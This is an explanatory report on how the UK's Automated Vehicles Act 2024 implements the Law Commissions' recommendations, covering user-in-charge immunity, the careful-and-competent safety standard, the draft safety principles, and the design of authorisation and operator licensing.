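# Implementing the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 and the Law Commissions' recommendations led by Nicholas Paines KC

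## What the Law Commissions recommended and what Parliament enacted, 2018 to 2024

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which became law on 20 May 2024, lets ministers authorise vehicles to drive themselves on roads in England, Wales and Scotland. Most of its design comes from *Automated Vehicles*, a joint report with 75 recommendations that the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission published on 26 January 2022. The Commissions are public bodies that propose law reforms but cannot enact them. The Act leaves ministers to set much of the detail through secondary legislation, the rules they make under powers in an Act. They expect the full scheme to start in late 2027.

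### The review

British road law has long regulated how manufacturers build vehicles separately from how drivers behave. A self-driving car fits neither category, because its driving system is equipment that also determines how the car behaves on the road. If the car runs a red light, there may be no driver to hold responsible under the old rules.

In 2018 the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, a government unit, asked the two Commissions to review the law on automated vehicles. Burness Paull noted in *Knight Rider becomes reality* that the Chancellor, Philip Hammond, had pledged genuine driverless cars on British roads by 2021. Parliament was already passing the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which makes an insurer pay the victim directly when a self-driving vehicle causes an accident. The Act did not settle who, if anyone, commits an offence when no human is driving.

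The centre's terms of reference covered that question along with passenger transport, interference with vehicles and the protection of other road users. They excluded whether automation is a good idea and, for the most part, data protection and cybersecurity. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission said that nobody had previously asked them to reform the law ahead of a technology, so they chose to leave regulators more discretion than a mature industry would need.

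The Law Commissions consulted three times. The first paper, in November 2018, covered safety and liability and drew 178 written responses. The second, in October 2019, covered passenger services and drew 109. The third, in December 2020, set out a complete framework and drew 117. The Commissions also held more than 350 meetings. They changed at least one major proposal as a result. They had proposed a separate regime for driverless passenger services, but respondents told them the distinctions were too complex to apply, so they replaced it with one operator licence for every vehicle that travels without a responsible person inside.

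Nicholas Paines KC (then QC) was one of the five Law Commissioners for England and Wales when the project began and when it ended, and was responsible for public law. David Bartos was his Scottish counterpart when the report was published. Staff lawyers led the drafting and all the Commissioners signed the report, so its reasoning can't be credited to Paines personally.

Paines's statements in his own name are brief. When the Law Commission announced the second consultation in 2019, he said self-driving cars could "revolutionise mass transit" through safety, efficiency and accessibility, and urged as many people as possible to respond. In *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced*, the Law Commission's press release for the final report, he spoke of an "unprecedented opportunity to promote public acceptance" through the recommendations on safety assurance.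 He added that the reforms could clarify legal liability and put accessibility first from the start, especially for older and disabled people. These launch-day remarks show which parts of the report he chose to emphasise in public, but little about how he would have settled its harder trade-offs.

### When the person in the driving seat stops being the driver

The report's central idea is that the person in the driving seat stops being responsible for the driving once an authorised self-driving feature takes over. While a person is driving, even with very good assistance, they remain responsible for everything the car does.

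The argument for a hard line rests on what researchers call the problem of passivity. People are worse at watching a task than at doing it, and they respond poorly to problems once their attention drifts. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission concluded, in their summary of the report, that the law should not blame people for missing things they had been told they need not watch for. They applied this principle more strictly than some other countries. German law expects the user to react to "obvious circumstances", and French law expects the user to react to emergency vehicles. The Commissions rejected both exceptions, partly because a user who is deaf or playing loud music may not hear a siren.

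A user must respond only to a transition demand, which is the car's signal for the human to take over. The Commissions wanted the demand to reach several senses at once, for example through a sound and a vibrating seat, and to leave the user enough time to work out what is happening on the road. Research reviews suggested that ten seconds might be enough, though the evidence was limited. If nobody responds, the car must limit the danger, at minimum by coming to a controlled stop in its lane.

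Parliament set out the self-driving test in section 1 of the Act. A vehicle passes if it was designed or adapted so that a feature would let it travel autonomously, and if it can do so safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the vehicle's motion and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, so a car can pass even though it will occasionally break a traffic rule. The Secretary of State for Transport judges how much risk is acceptable, guided by a statement of safety principles that must aim at least at the level of careful and competent human drivers. A car may also pass only for certain places and conditions, such as motorways in daylight.

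Three legal actors then share out what used to be the driver's job:

- The authorised self-driving entity is the company answerable for how the vehicle drives, usually its manufacturer or software developer.
- The user-in-charge is a person in the vehicle who could take control but isn't driving while the feature is engaged.
- The no-user-in-charge operator is a licensed organisation that oversees journeys with no such person on board.

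### A car that speeds

Suppose a car does 85 mph on a 70 mph motorway while its authorised feature is engaged. A commuter sits in the driving seat, watching a film on the built-in screen, which the government has allowed since 2022. (Using a phone remains an offence.)

Under section 47, a user-in-charge commits no offence that arises from the way the vehicle drives, so a commuter whose car speeds while driving itself has not committed a speeding offence. The Act instead treats the car as having "committed a traffic infraction", its term for anything that would be an offence or incur a penalty charge if a person had been in control. The Secretary of State can respond by fining the authorised self-driving entity, ordering it to fix the problem or make redress, or suspending its authorisation. The Commissions preferred these sanctions to prosecution because they wanted companies to report faults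 and learn from them. Since this depends on companies being candid, the Act makes it a crime to mislead regulators about safety.

The commuter's immunity has limits, most of which can arise in ordinary use. If the commuter ignores a transition demand, they become liable as a driver when the transition period ends, whether or not their hands are on the wheel, unless the car then fails to deal safely with an unresponsive user, as it is required to. If the commuter takes over at 85 mph, they are not at fault for the car's speed at that instant, but they are at fault if they fail to slow down as a careful and competent driver would. Anyone who deliberately interferes with the equipment to engage the feature where it isn't authorised loses the immunity. The user also remains responsible for tolls, insurance, children's seat belts and staying sober.

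A person who claims the immunity in court must also prove that they were a user-in-charge at the time, and ordinarily that no transition period had run out. The Commissions recommended storing a record of each activation, transition demand and detected collision for 39 months. They had insurance claims in mind, but these records would also be the obvious evidence in a speeding case.

A car travelling empty needs a feature authorised for use with no user-in-charge, and a licensed operator must oversee the trip. If the car speeds, the authorised self-driving entity is still responsible. The operator must detect and respond to problems during the journey, and typically must keep the vehicle insured and roadworthy. Anyone riding in the back is a passenger. The split between the two companies may be less clear than it sounds, because under section 44 the operator is also "responsible" for the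 vehicle during the trip. In practice, one company may well hold both roles.

An owner commits a new criminal offence by sending out a car whose feature requires a user-in-charge when nobody is in a position to control it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the car kills someone.

### From report to statute

The government replied on 19 August 2022 in the Department for Transport's *Connected and Automated Mobility 2025* (2022). By then, Hammond's date had passed and the official list of self-driving vehicles under the 2018 Act was still empty. Wong, in *UK lays out ambitions for Connected and Automated Mobility*, judged that ministers had expressly accepted the vast majority of the legislative recommendations. Ministers planned to put these recommendations in a broad Transport Bill, but in November 2023 they introduced a separate Automated Vehicles Bill in the House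 of Lords. Clause 1 of the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Bill [HL]* contained the self-driving test from the start. Lewis Silkin's *Green light for self-driving cars* (2024) describes the Bill's passage as relatively uncontroversial.

The Act's main parts follow the report's groups of recommendations closely:

| Part of the Act | Main recommendations | Fixed in the Act | Left to later rules |
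|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Regulatory scheme | 2, 6–30, 51–60, 65 | Self-driving test, a responsible entity for each authorised vehicle, sanctions, offences of misleading regulators | Statement of safety principles, authorisation requirements, operator licensing |
| 2. Criminal liability | 39–50, 66, 68 | The user's immunity and its limits, new offences | Adjustments to how older traffic laws apply to users-in-charge |
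| 3. Policing and investigation | 32 | Inspectors who investigate without assigning blame, powers to seize vehicles | What happens to a seized vehicle |
| 4. Marketing | 34–38 | Two offences of misleading marketing | The list of restricted words and symbols |
| 5. Passenger permits | 61–64 | Power to grant permits, local consent | Application procedure, fees, maximum duration |
| 6. Existing regimes | 8 | Power to adapt type approval, the technical certification of vehicle models | The new technical requirements |

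PACTS (2024), a road safety council, called the result framework legislation, and the right-hand column supports that description. Some of the gaps are large enough to stop the scheme from working. The Secretary of State cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles. Operator licensing is formally optional, since ministers "may" create it, but the ordinary route to running an empty car requires a licensed operator. The Commissions had asked for flexibility, and several of their recommendations are requests for powers to make rules later, so it would be unfair to call this a retreat from their report.

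The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* first say that the Act "implements" the review's recommendations and some pages later say, more accurately, that it "largely reflects" them.

Parliament weakened the Commissions' recommendations most clearly on accessibility, one of the three themes Paines had picked out. The Commissions wanted a statutory advisory panel of disabled and older people's representatives, industry and the equality regulator. A passenger service would get a permit only if the panel thought it likely to improve understanding of how to serve older and disabled passengers. In 2022 the Department for Transport promised an identical panel but declined to put it in legislation. Under section 87, the authority granting a permit need only "have regard" to whether the service will improve that understanding, as one consideration among several.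 Permit holders must, however, publish reports on how they meet these passengers' needs.

The Act also makes companies easier to sanction than the Commissions had recommended. The Commissions would have allowed sanctions where the self-driving feature had caused an infraction. Officials doubted that anyone could always prove causation, particularly in the early years, and discussed the point with the Commissions. The Act requires only that the feature was engaged when the car broke the rule. This seems right, because a regulator that had to find the software fault before it could act on a car travelling at 85 mph would seldom be able to act.

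Ministers narrowed the marketing offences to communications aimed at people who use vehicles, so a business can still market an unauthorised system to another business as self-driving. The Commissions had also proposed that the statute list the banned terms, including "self-driving" and "driverless", but the UK Parliament left ministers to specify them.

The report also described an authorisation authority and an in-use regulator, which would monitor vehicles already on the road and enforce the rules. Parliament gave both roles to the Secretary of State, with an option to pass some sanctioning work to traffic commissioners. The minister who drafts the safety principles will therefore also decide which vehicles meet them and report each year on how those vehicles perform. The Commissions had asked for an independent unit to investigate collisions, but the Act provides for inspectors who are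 civil servants, directed by more senior inspectors.

The Act also departs from the Commissions' recommendations on smaller points. Recommendation 49 proposed a defence in Scotland for a user who has a sudden medical emergency just as they have to resume driving, but sections 46 to 52, which govern the user's legal position, do not create one. The Commissions also proposed a statutory duty to share data with insurers, which the Act leaves to regulations. Parliament added a power, which the Commissions had not recommended, to make English and Welsh traffic authorities supply speed limits, road closures and similar orders in digital form for vehicles to use.

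The Law Commissions' report itself left one gap. Under the 2018 Act an insurer pays only if the self-driving vehicle "caused" the accident, and it is unclear how far that implies fault, for example when a self-driving car stops without warning, the car behind it stops too, and a third car hits the second. McCormick (2022), in *The Law Commission publishes Automated Vehicles report*, wrote that many were disappointed that the report left this unchanged, along with the 2018 Act's convoluted rule for reducing compensation when victims are partly at fault. Most insurers had wanted guidance so that they could price the risk. The Commissions called the existing law "good enough for now", and 38 of the 58 respondents who answered the question agreed with waiting for real cases. The Commissions asked the government to step in quickly if disputes began to delay claimants or stop insurers from setting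 prices.

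## Setting the safety standard, from June 2025

The Law Commissions did not decide how safe a self-driving car should be. In their third consultation they offered three possible standards, and none won a majority. Of the 89 respondents, 24 wanted the cars to be safer than the average human driver, 22 as safe as a competent and careful driver, and five as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault. The other 38 proposed variations or different approaches.

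The average driver is a lower standard than it sounds, because the average includes people who drive drunk, distracted, half asleep or disqualified. Competent and careful drivers cause very few accidents. Some developers still preferred the average as a starting point. Five AI argued that nobody could prove a much higher level of safety before deployment, and the motor industry's trade body argued that waiting for one would cause needless casualties. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents and the insurer Direct Line wanted the standard to be a competent and careful driver. Transport for London wanted a higher standard than any of the three options.

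The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission saw a problem with the average that has little to do with statistics. Britain responds to terrible driving by punishing drivers, and courts in England and Wales imprisoned 3,214 people for causing death or serious injury by driving between 2009 and 2018. If machines only had to match the average, some of their crashes could resemble a drunk driver's, and regulators would have to accept those crashes as part of the scheme. Even so, the Commissions thought that ministers should decide how much risk the public ought to bear, because the question is political. They made two recommendations:

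- Recommendation 6: the Act should require the Secretary of State to publish a standard against which the safety of automated driving "can be measured", including a comparison with the harm that human drivers cause in Great Britain.
- Recommendation 7: both the authority that authorises vehicles and the regulator that monitors them on the road should have regard to that standard.

The Commissions expected the standard to be most useful after deployment. They accepted that there would be too little driving before then to judge safety statistically. They cited a calculation by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, that a fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles to show with 95% confidence that it killed 20% fewer people than the average US driver.

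In 2022, ministers proposed the competent and careful driver as the safety standard, with 56% of respondents in favour and 39% against. Section 2 of the Act then gave the statement of safety principles two aims: authorised vehicles should meet at least the careful and competent standard, and their use should make Britain's roads safer than they would have been without them. A fleet could achieve one aim without the other. For example, if careful robotaxis drew passengers off buses, which are much safer than most road vehicles, they might leave people less safe overall.

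Section 2 also makes the standard easier to change than to set. Both Houses must approve the original statement, but a revised one takes effect after 40 days unless either House objects. A minister could therefore set the standard at the minimum and tighten it later.

### What people think a careful driver is

The standard already applies to human drivers, who commit the offence of careless driving if they fall below it. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes it as the legal benchmark for whether a human is driving safely. Courts apply it case by case and have never had to turn it into a specification for a machine.

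The Department for Transport held a call for evidence on the safety standard from 10 June to 1 September 2025. It received 80 responses, including 11 from safety and road-user groups, nine from insurers and seven from developers or manufacturers, but recorded none from disability groups. Respondents described careful driving mostly through behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and braking smoothly, and no clear definition emerged. Several industry respondents thought comparing automated vehicles with human drivers was unhelpful and preferred to rely on the safety case, the structured argument with evidence that a manufacturer will submit for international approval.

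The Department also commissioned six workshops, two each in Leicester, Stirling and Acle, a rural part of Norfolk. The 84 participants met in separate groups of drivers and non-drivers. According to the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), the share who called "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark rose from 37.9% before the workshops to 72.6% afterwards.

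That rise is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants became more supportive of the benchmark after facilitators showed them a chart placing it well above the average driver, as a "golden standard", and the researchers acknowledge that this may have raised support beyond what the wording alone would have produced. They recommend defining the benchmark as the standard of "the very best drivers", but in law it is the level that every driver must reach. People who supported it in Leicester or Acle may therefore have been supporting something stricter than the Act's minimum.

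The researchers advised the Department to base the principles on behaviour, because participants thought in those terms, and also to specify outcome measures for vehicles in service. The Department followed the advice on behaviour and left the outcome measures for later.

### The ten draft principles

On 17 June 2026 the Department for Transport published a draft statement and invited comments until 9 September. The draft contains ten principles, which fall into four groups:

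| What they govern | Draft principle | What the vehicle should do |
|---|---|---|
| Driving skill | 2. Maintain control | Drive smoothly and stably, including during unexpected events |
| Driving skill | 3. Predict, detect and respond to hazards | Act in time to avoid or reduce harm |
| Driving skill | 4. Adapt to road and weather conditions | Adjust its driving to keep safe margins |
| Rules and signals | 1. Follow traffic law and the Highway Code | Obey speed limits, signs, markings and temporary restrictions |
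| Rules and signals | 5. Behave predictably | Signal clearly and move in ways that others understand |
| Other people | 6. Improve road safety for all | Minimise risk, with no disproportionate increase for any group |
| Other people | 7. Interact safely with all road users | Show consideration to those most at risk, such as cyclists, children and disabled people |
| Other people | 8. Interact safely with emergency services | Detect and respond to their instructions |
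| Limits and location | 9. Drive itself only within its design limits | Recognise those limits and have a plan for when it may exceed them |
| Limits and location | 10. Suit the territory | Be designed for local conditions, with any human comparison drawn from similar places and from sober, attentive, law-abiding British drivers |

Much of this resembles what driving examiners assess. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which runs driving tests, and the Vehicle Certification Agency, which approves vehicle models, have worked together to turn the examiners' framework into a set of behavioural competencies for automated vehicles. Officials will first use these in commercial pilots, to assess applications for vehicle special orders, which exempt unusual vehicles from standard construction rules. The Department expects the competencies to support authorisation later. The Dutch vehicle authority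 is considering a similar approach for automated lane-keeping, modelled on a driver good enough to train as an examiner.

Principle 6 doesn't fit this approach, because an examiner can watch a car approach a roundabout but cannot tell from one car whether road safety in Great Britain is improving. The principle is also weaker than the Commissions' position on fairness, which was that existing groups of road users should not face greater risks than they do now. The draft rules out only a "disproportionate" increase in risk, so it could allow a small extra risk to motorcyclists if everyone else became much safer.

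The draft does not rank the principles either. Non-drivers in Acle wanted automated cars to stick to the law "unless avoiding an accident", and a careful human would probably agree. Under the draft, a car that has to cross a road marking to avoid a child must satisfy both the principle on traffic law and the principle on hazards, and officials will have to judge the balance between them.

The Department deliberately excluded cybersecurity, software updates and the handover back to a human from the standard, and plans to deal with them elsewhere in the scheme. It also excluded explainability, meaning whether anyone can work out why the car acted as it did. In the call for evidence, 61% of those who answered agreed with the exclusions proposed then, and 26% did not.

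### Should the bar be higher?

The Department for Transport has set the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent human drivers, the lowest level the Act allows. Its *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026) calls this standard "high" because it is above the average human driver, which is true, but Parliament had already ruled out using the average driver as the standard.

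Supporters of a higher standard argue that matching a human driver seems an unambitious target for a computer, which does not get tired or drunk and can watch in every direction at once. Several respondents in 2025 added that the public forgives human mistakes more readily than a machine's. The law firm DWF's *Is public confidence slowing the development of self driving cars* (2025) argues that the aim should be to reduce and ultimately eliminate deaths and serious injuries. CIHT (2026), the professional body for highways and transportation, wants a measurable reduction in both. The Department cited survey research by the consultancy DG Cities suggesting that a level above careful and competent could significantly increase public support.

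The Department replied that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that many of the behaviours people proposed for one also appeared in their descriptions of ordinary careful driving. It added that a draft United Nations regulation on automated driving systems uses the careful and competent level, so a stricter British rule would impose extra requirements on developers, slow authorisation and delay the safety benefits.

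The point about definitions is weak, since the Department's call for evidence did not produce a clear definition of careful and competent driving. The point about delay is stronger, but it depends on how much safer the technology already is than human drivers. For evidence on this, the Department turned to Waymo, the US robotaxi company. Waymo's peer-reviewed research covers 56.7 million miles with no human at the wheel, up to January 2025. It reports 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had, 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, and 82% fewer for both cyclists and motorcyclists. A separate insurance study, over 25.3 million miles, found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for drivers overall.

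These large differences support the view that automated cars can be safer than average drivers, but they are much weaker evidence that the cars can be safer than careful British drivers. The Department acknowledged that the figures come from one operator and from outside the UK, and the London Assembly also has doubts about US safety data. A company could hardly rely on such figures under draft principle 10, under which comparisons should use comparable places and unimpaired British drivers.

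The Waymo figures also weaken the argument that a higher standard would cause delay. A company whose cars already have 85% fewer serious crashes than average drivers might meet one easily. That depends on how much safer than average a careful and competent driver is, and the Department gives no estimate. The Commissions had suggested requiring a percentage improvement every five years, which would let early vehicles onto the road without fixing the standard at their level. The 40-day procedure would suit this approach well, but the draft contains nothing like it.

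### Can anyone measure it?

Some respondents and workshop participants asked for a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The Department declined, arguing that early deployments will be too small to produce statistically significant results, that risk varies between types of road, that some police forces' collision records are unreliable, and that casualty figures arrive too late to inform an authorisation.

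The argument about small fleets is easy to check. If human drivers are involved in *r* deaths per mile, an automated fleet with the same rate has a chance of about e^(−*rn*) of covering *n* miles without a death. That chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so a fleet needs about 3/*r* miles without a death before anyone can say with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

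The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* gives 1,602 deaths in 2024 over 340 billion vehicle miles, or 4.7 per billion miles. The fleet would need about 640 million miles. If each car in a pilot fleet of 100 drove 50,000 miles a year, which is a generous assumption, the fleet would cover 5 million miles a year and need almost 130 years. (Deaths fell to 1,538 in 2025. TRL (2026), a transport research company, gives that year's rate as four per billion miles, apparently rounded, which would make it 150 years.)

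This calculation understates the difficulty, because a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a one-in-20 chance of passing. It also uses the death rate for all drivers. Careful drivers presumably have a lower rate, which would require even more miles.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, though, and the same sum gives very different answers for them:

| Outcome, at 2024 rates | Casualties per billion vehicle miles | Miles needed without one | Years for 100 cars |
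|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 4.7 | 640 million | 128 |
| Deaths and serious injuries | 87 | 35 million | 7 |
| All reported casualties | 377 | 8 million | 1.6 |

A fleet of 1,000 cars would cover 35 million miles in about eight months. A practical test would need more miles than that, because it would have to tolerate some casualties. It would also have to adjust for the kinds of road the cars use and for minor injuries that never reach police records, since an automated car may log a bump that two human drivers would settle between themselves. Statisticians can work on these problems, and solving them wouldn't require a century of driving.

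The draft statement departs from recommendation 6, in which the Commissions asked for a standard for judging the cars' safety once they were on the road. The draft adds no safety outcomes to the two aims in the Act, and principle 10 controls how companies compare their vehicles with human drivers without requiring any comparison. The Department is right that a numerical target would be a poor test for authorisation, but the Commissions never proposed one for that purpose.

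The Department offers an inference instead of a measure of safety. It reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles together will be as safe as careful and competent drivers, and the roads will become safer. This is plausible for people, because someone who handles an hour of varied traffic well can usually handle the next hour. It is less secure for software, which may drive well on a test route and then make the same strange mistake in every car in the fleet. Respondents raised this concern in 2025, and the Department accepts that automated vehicles may bring different risks. Data on outcomes would show whether the inference is correct.

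### After the car is on the road

Under Recommendation 7, the in-use regulator would also have applied the standard. The Department seemed to have this in mind in 2025. Pitts's *Response to the Statement of Safety Principles for AVs* lists the three uses then under discussion: checks before deployment, monitoring and compliance checks afterwards, and an annual assessment of performance. Of the 60 people and organisations that commented on using the standard after deployment, 57% agreed with the Department's description and 13% disagreed.

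By June 2026 the Department had made authorisation the statement's "primary focus" and kept the annual assessment as its other statutory purpose. The Department now treats enforcement as a possible wider use. Lightwood (2026), the minister responsible, told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the Secretary of State "may" have regard to the principles when deciding whether to investigate an incident or impose a sanction, whereas the Commissions had said "should".

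Under section 1(8) of the Act, the Secretary of State must have "particular regard" to the statement whenever assessing whether a vehicle can travel autonomously and safely. This duty is wider than the consultation suggests. The Department describes it as a duty "at authorisation", but the subsection does not contain those words. The same assessment can arise after authorisation, because section 8 allows the Secretary of State to suspend or withdraw an authorisation if the vehicle no longer passes the self-driving test.

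Suppose an authorised car keeps braking hard for shadows, and other cars keep running into it. The car may not have broken any traffic rule. To withdraw its authorisation on safety grounds, the Secretary of State would have to ask whether it still passes the test and consider the principle on predictable behaviour. If the same car ran a red light, the Secretary of State could fine the company without considering the principles. The draft and the Act together therefore meet recommendation 7 for the most serious safety decisions, but the draft leaves it optional for everyday enforcement.

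Section 38 partly fills both gaps. It requires the Secretary of State to monitor how authorised vehicles perform, assess how far their performance is consistent with the statement, and publish conclusions every year. The draft adds that this monitoring will assess whether the vehicles are meeting the Act's two aims, which should mean some comparison with human drivers. Most respondents who suggested measures for the report wanted collision or casualty statistics. Many also wanted near misses included, but several industry respondents opposed this as neither useful nor practical. The Department has not yet chosen which measures to use.

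The annual report will be a weaker tool than the one the Commissions described. They wanted regulators to suspend authorisation if vehicles consistently failed the standard, but the Secretary of State does not have to act on a poor report. Section 38 concerns the general performance of all authorised vehicles, so a good average could hide one company's poor record. The report also leaves out pilot vehicles that run without authorisation, although their mileage will be the first British evidence.

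The Department does not appear to have announced a decision on the draft by early December 2026. Lightwood expects to put a final statement before Parliament in 2027. The first reporting period lasts 12 months from the month of the first authorisation. If the first authorisation comes in late 2027, the first official assessment of whether the cars are as safe as careful and competent drivers will arrive in late 2028 at the earliest.

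## Designing authorisation and operator licensing, from December 2025

A vehicle that meets the safety standard will still need type approval and authorisation, and a licensed operator if it is to travel with no user-in-charge. From 4 December 2025 to 5 March 2026 the government ran a call for evidence on how these steps should work. The document, the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), contains 125 questions and few proposals, so most of the permanent scheme is still undecided:

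| Step | Settled | Still a question |
|---|---|---|
| Type approval | A United Nations regulation, adopted in June 2026 | How to fit it into British approval schemes |
| Authorisation | A separate decision on each self-driving feature | What evidence an application needs |
| Self-driving entity | It must have good repute, sound finances and competence | How officials will judge these |
| Software changes | The entity must keep the vehicle passing the self-driving test | Which changes need a new authorisation |
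| Operator | Ministers may create a licensing scheme | Almost all the detail, including staffing and remote driving |
| Transition demand | It must give the user long enough to take over | Whether to set a minimum time |
| Fines | Ministers must set a maximum | The amount |
| Insurers' data | Ministers may require companies to share it | What to store, for how long, and who sees it |

The Department for Transport had not responded to the evidence by mid-June 2026. No response or draft regulations appear to have followed by early December.

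### Approving the vehicle

Britain takes most of its technical rules for new vehicles from UN regulations. Until 2026 the UN regulation on automated driving covered only lane-keeping systems on motorway-type roads. On 24 June 2026 a UN vehicle standards forum adopted a much broader regulation, which covers cars, buses, vans, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, lists it as number 185.

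UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must have an audited system for managing safety over the vehicle's life, credible test tools (including simulators), and evidence that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. They must also record safety data and report on performance after deployment. The forum amended about 90 older regulations too, partly so that they work for vehicles with no steering wheel or pedals. UN News expected the new regulation to take effect about a month after adoption.

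Ministers still have to fit it into British type approval, and the Department asked which schemes need changing. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission had recommended two routes, one international and one domestic (recommendation 8). In its *Call for Evidence* response (2026), the technology industry's trade body, techUK, asks for UN approval to satisfy every technical safety requirement, with no extra British tests.

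That seems sensible for an ordinary car or van, since a manufacturer will want to build one model for many countries. A domestic route would matter more for unusual vehicles. A small delivery pod might fall within the UN regulation as a light four-wheeler, but when the Department wrote the call for evidence, Britain had only a provisional type approval scheme for that category. The provisional scheme expires on 31 December 2027, around the time the full self-driving scheme is meant to start.

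### Authorising each feature

Authorisation, unlike type approval, changes who is legally the driver. The Vehicle Certification Agency will handle both. Each authorisation must specify whether a feature needs a user-in-charge, how it is switched on and off, and where and in what conditions it may drive. These requirements closely follow recommendation 9. One car could have a motorway feature that needs a user-in-charge and a parking feature that doesn't.

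Respondents disagreed about how to keep a vehicle within those limits. *Call for Evidence*, a response from the insurance law firm DAC Beachcroft, supports enforced geofencing, meaning that software stops the feature from working outside a mapped area. The *Joint AESIN & ITS UK Response to the call for evidence*, from two transport technology bodies, also supports it and warns that a vehicle outside its limits might stop and block a live carriageway. techUK opposes prescribing any method and would let manufacturers show how their own systems stay within bounds. The law already requires a boundary, so the dispute is about who chooses how to enforce it. Geofencing could only be part of the answer, because a map can't detect fog.

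Recommendation 12 would have required a company to submit a safety case and an equality impact assessment. The safety case remains, at least at the earlier type approval stage, since Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the UN regulation as built around one. It is still undecided whether the company must submit it again for authorisation. techUK wants officials to avoid reopening questions that type approval has settled, while AESIN and ITS UK want a full safety case with a report from an independent assessor.

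The equality impact assessment has largely disappeared. None of the 125 questions mentions it, and the Department invited comments only on the equality duty that binds public bodies. An assessment by the company could have shown, for example, whether its system detects wheelchair users as reliably as other pedestrians. Ministers could still require one under their general power to set authorisation requirements.

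### The company behind the vehicle

The checks on a self-driving entity are based on those in bus and lorry licensing. Good repute covers matters such as criminal convictions and disciplinary findings. A company might show competence by submitting a documented safety management system that names who is responsible for what. Its finances must cover software updates throughout the vehicle's life, regulators' demands, and any penalties or redress. The Department suggested that an overdraft or insurance might count, so a company would not need to hold the full amount in cash.

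techUK asked officials to remember that many applicants are start-ups and to ignore a company's size, nationality and ownership. DAC Beachcroft put more weight on long-term solvency, because a company that collapses could leave its fleet unmanaged. That risk deserves more attention than it got. Every authorised vehicle must have a self-driving entity, but the Department did not ask who would take over if one failed. Without a successor, owners would presumably lose the self-driving feature they had paid for.

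An authorisation takes effect when it enters a public register, which must also record any suspension or withdrawal. DAC Beachcroft would add software versions, incident records and a way to look up individual vehicles, as people already can for MOT roadworthiness tests. techUK's main concern was protecting commercial and technical information. Insurers have reason to want prompt entries because, as DAC Beachcroft notes, when a car loses its authorisation the special insurance rules of the 2018 Act no longer apply and liability shifts back towards the person operating it.

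### When the software changes

A software update can change how a self-driving car behaves. UN Regulation 156 already governs how manufacturers carry out updates safely, but the Department has not decided which updates should require reauthorisation. A company that wants to add new roads or conditions will clearly need a variation, because an authorisation specifies where a feature may drive. It is less clear whether reauthorisation should be required for an update that changes how the car assesses gaps in traffic on the same roads.

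techUK wants officials to sort changes by risk, and points out that even a major change can make a vehicle safer. DAC Beachcroft wants a formal review of any significant update that affects safety, with reauthorisation where appropriate. AESIN and ITS UK suggest a "delta-safety case" for changes to sensors or operating limits, a short document showing what new hazards the change creates and how the vehicle performed when the company repeated its tests. This looks like the best of the three ideas. It would give officials evidence before release without making a company repeat the whole application, although an urgent safety fix would need a faster route.

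Someone also has to make sure that updates reach the vehicle. DAC Beachcroft considered adding a software check to the MOT, but new cars don't need a test for three years. Even then, an update released a week after a test could go uninstalled for 51 weeks. DAC Beachcroft concluded that the self-driving entity or operator should be responsible.

### A delivery van meets a closed road

Suppose a driverless van is delivering parcels. A software company is its authorised self-driving entity, and a parcel firm holds the operator's licence. A burst water main has closed a street on the route, and the closure isn't on the van's map.

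Recognising the barrier is part of driving, so the software company is responsible if the van drives past the "road closed" sign, which is a traffic infraction. CIHT's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, the highways professionals' response, gives several similar cases in which a database may conflict with the road, including temporary diversions and school streets that close to motor traffic twice a day.

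If the van stops correctly, the operator has to notice that it is stuck and respond. The Department expects operators to monitor their vehicles' locations, planned journeys, occupants and loads, and to deal with breakdowns, emergencies and the limits of the driving system.

The parcel firm might first use remote assistance. A worker in an operations centre looks at the scene and identifies an object or suggests a path, but the van's system decides whether to follow the advice and keeps final responsibility for the driving. If the van scrapes a parked car on the suggested path, the software company is still responsible for how the van drove. techUK would restrict assistants further, mainly to confirming a solution the system has already proposed.

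In remote driving, by contrast, the worker steers and brakes. The feature is presumably disengaged, so the worker would be responsible as a driver and need a driving licence. A poor connection is also far more dangerous, because the worker may not see a child step out until a moment too late. The 2022 report did not address remote driving, and the Law Commission advised on it separately in 2023.

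The Department asked about three uses of remote driving. A remote driver might move a broken-down van to the roadside, steer a working van past an obstacle so that it can continue, or routinely drive the stretch between a depot and the motorway. AESIN and ITS UK would allow remote driving only to bring a vehicle to a safe state. techUK also expects it to be exceptional, but says some companies may want it as an interim step between having a safety operator on board and going fully driverless. The routine use is the hardest to defend because it would make remote driving part of the normal service on roads the automated system can't handle.

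Both companies could be penalised if both contributed to a mistake. The Secretary of State cannot fine the software company for an infraction caused wholly by the operator's breach of its licensing rules. But if a poorly trained assistant suggested a bad path and the system also misjudged the gap, the breach would not be the whole cause, and the software company could still be fined. The parcel firm could be penalised separately for failing to train its staff.

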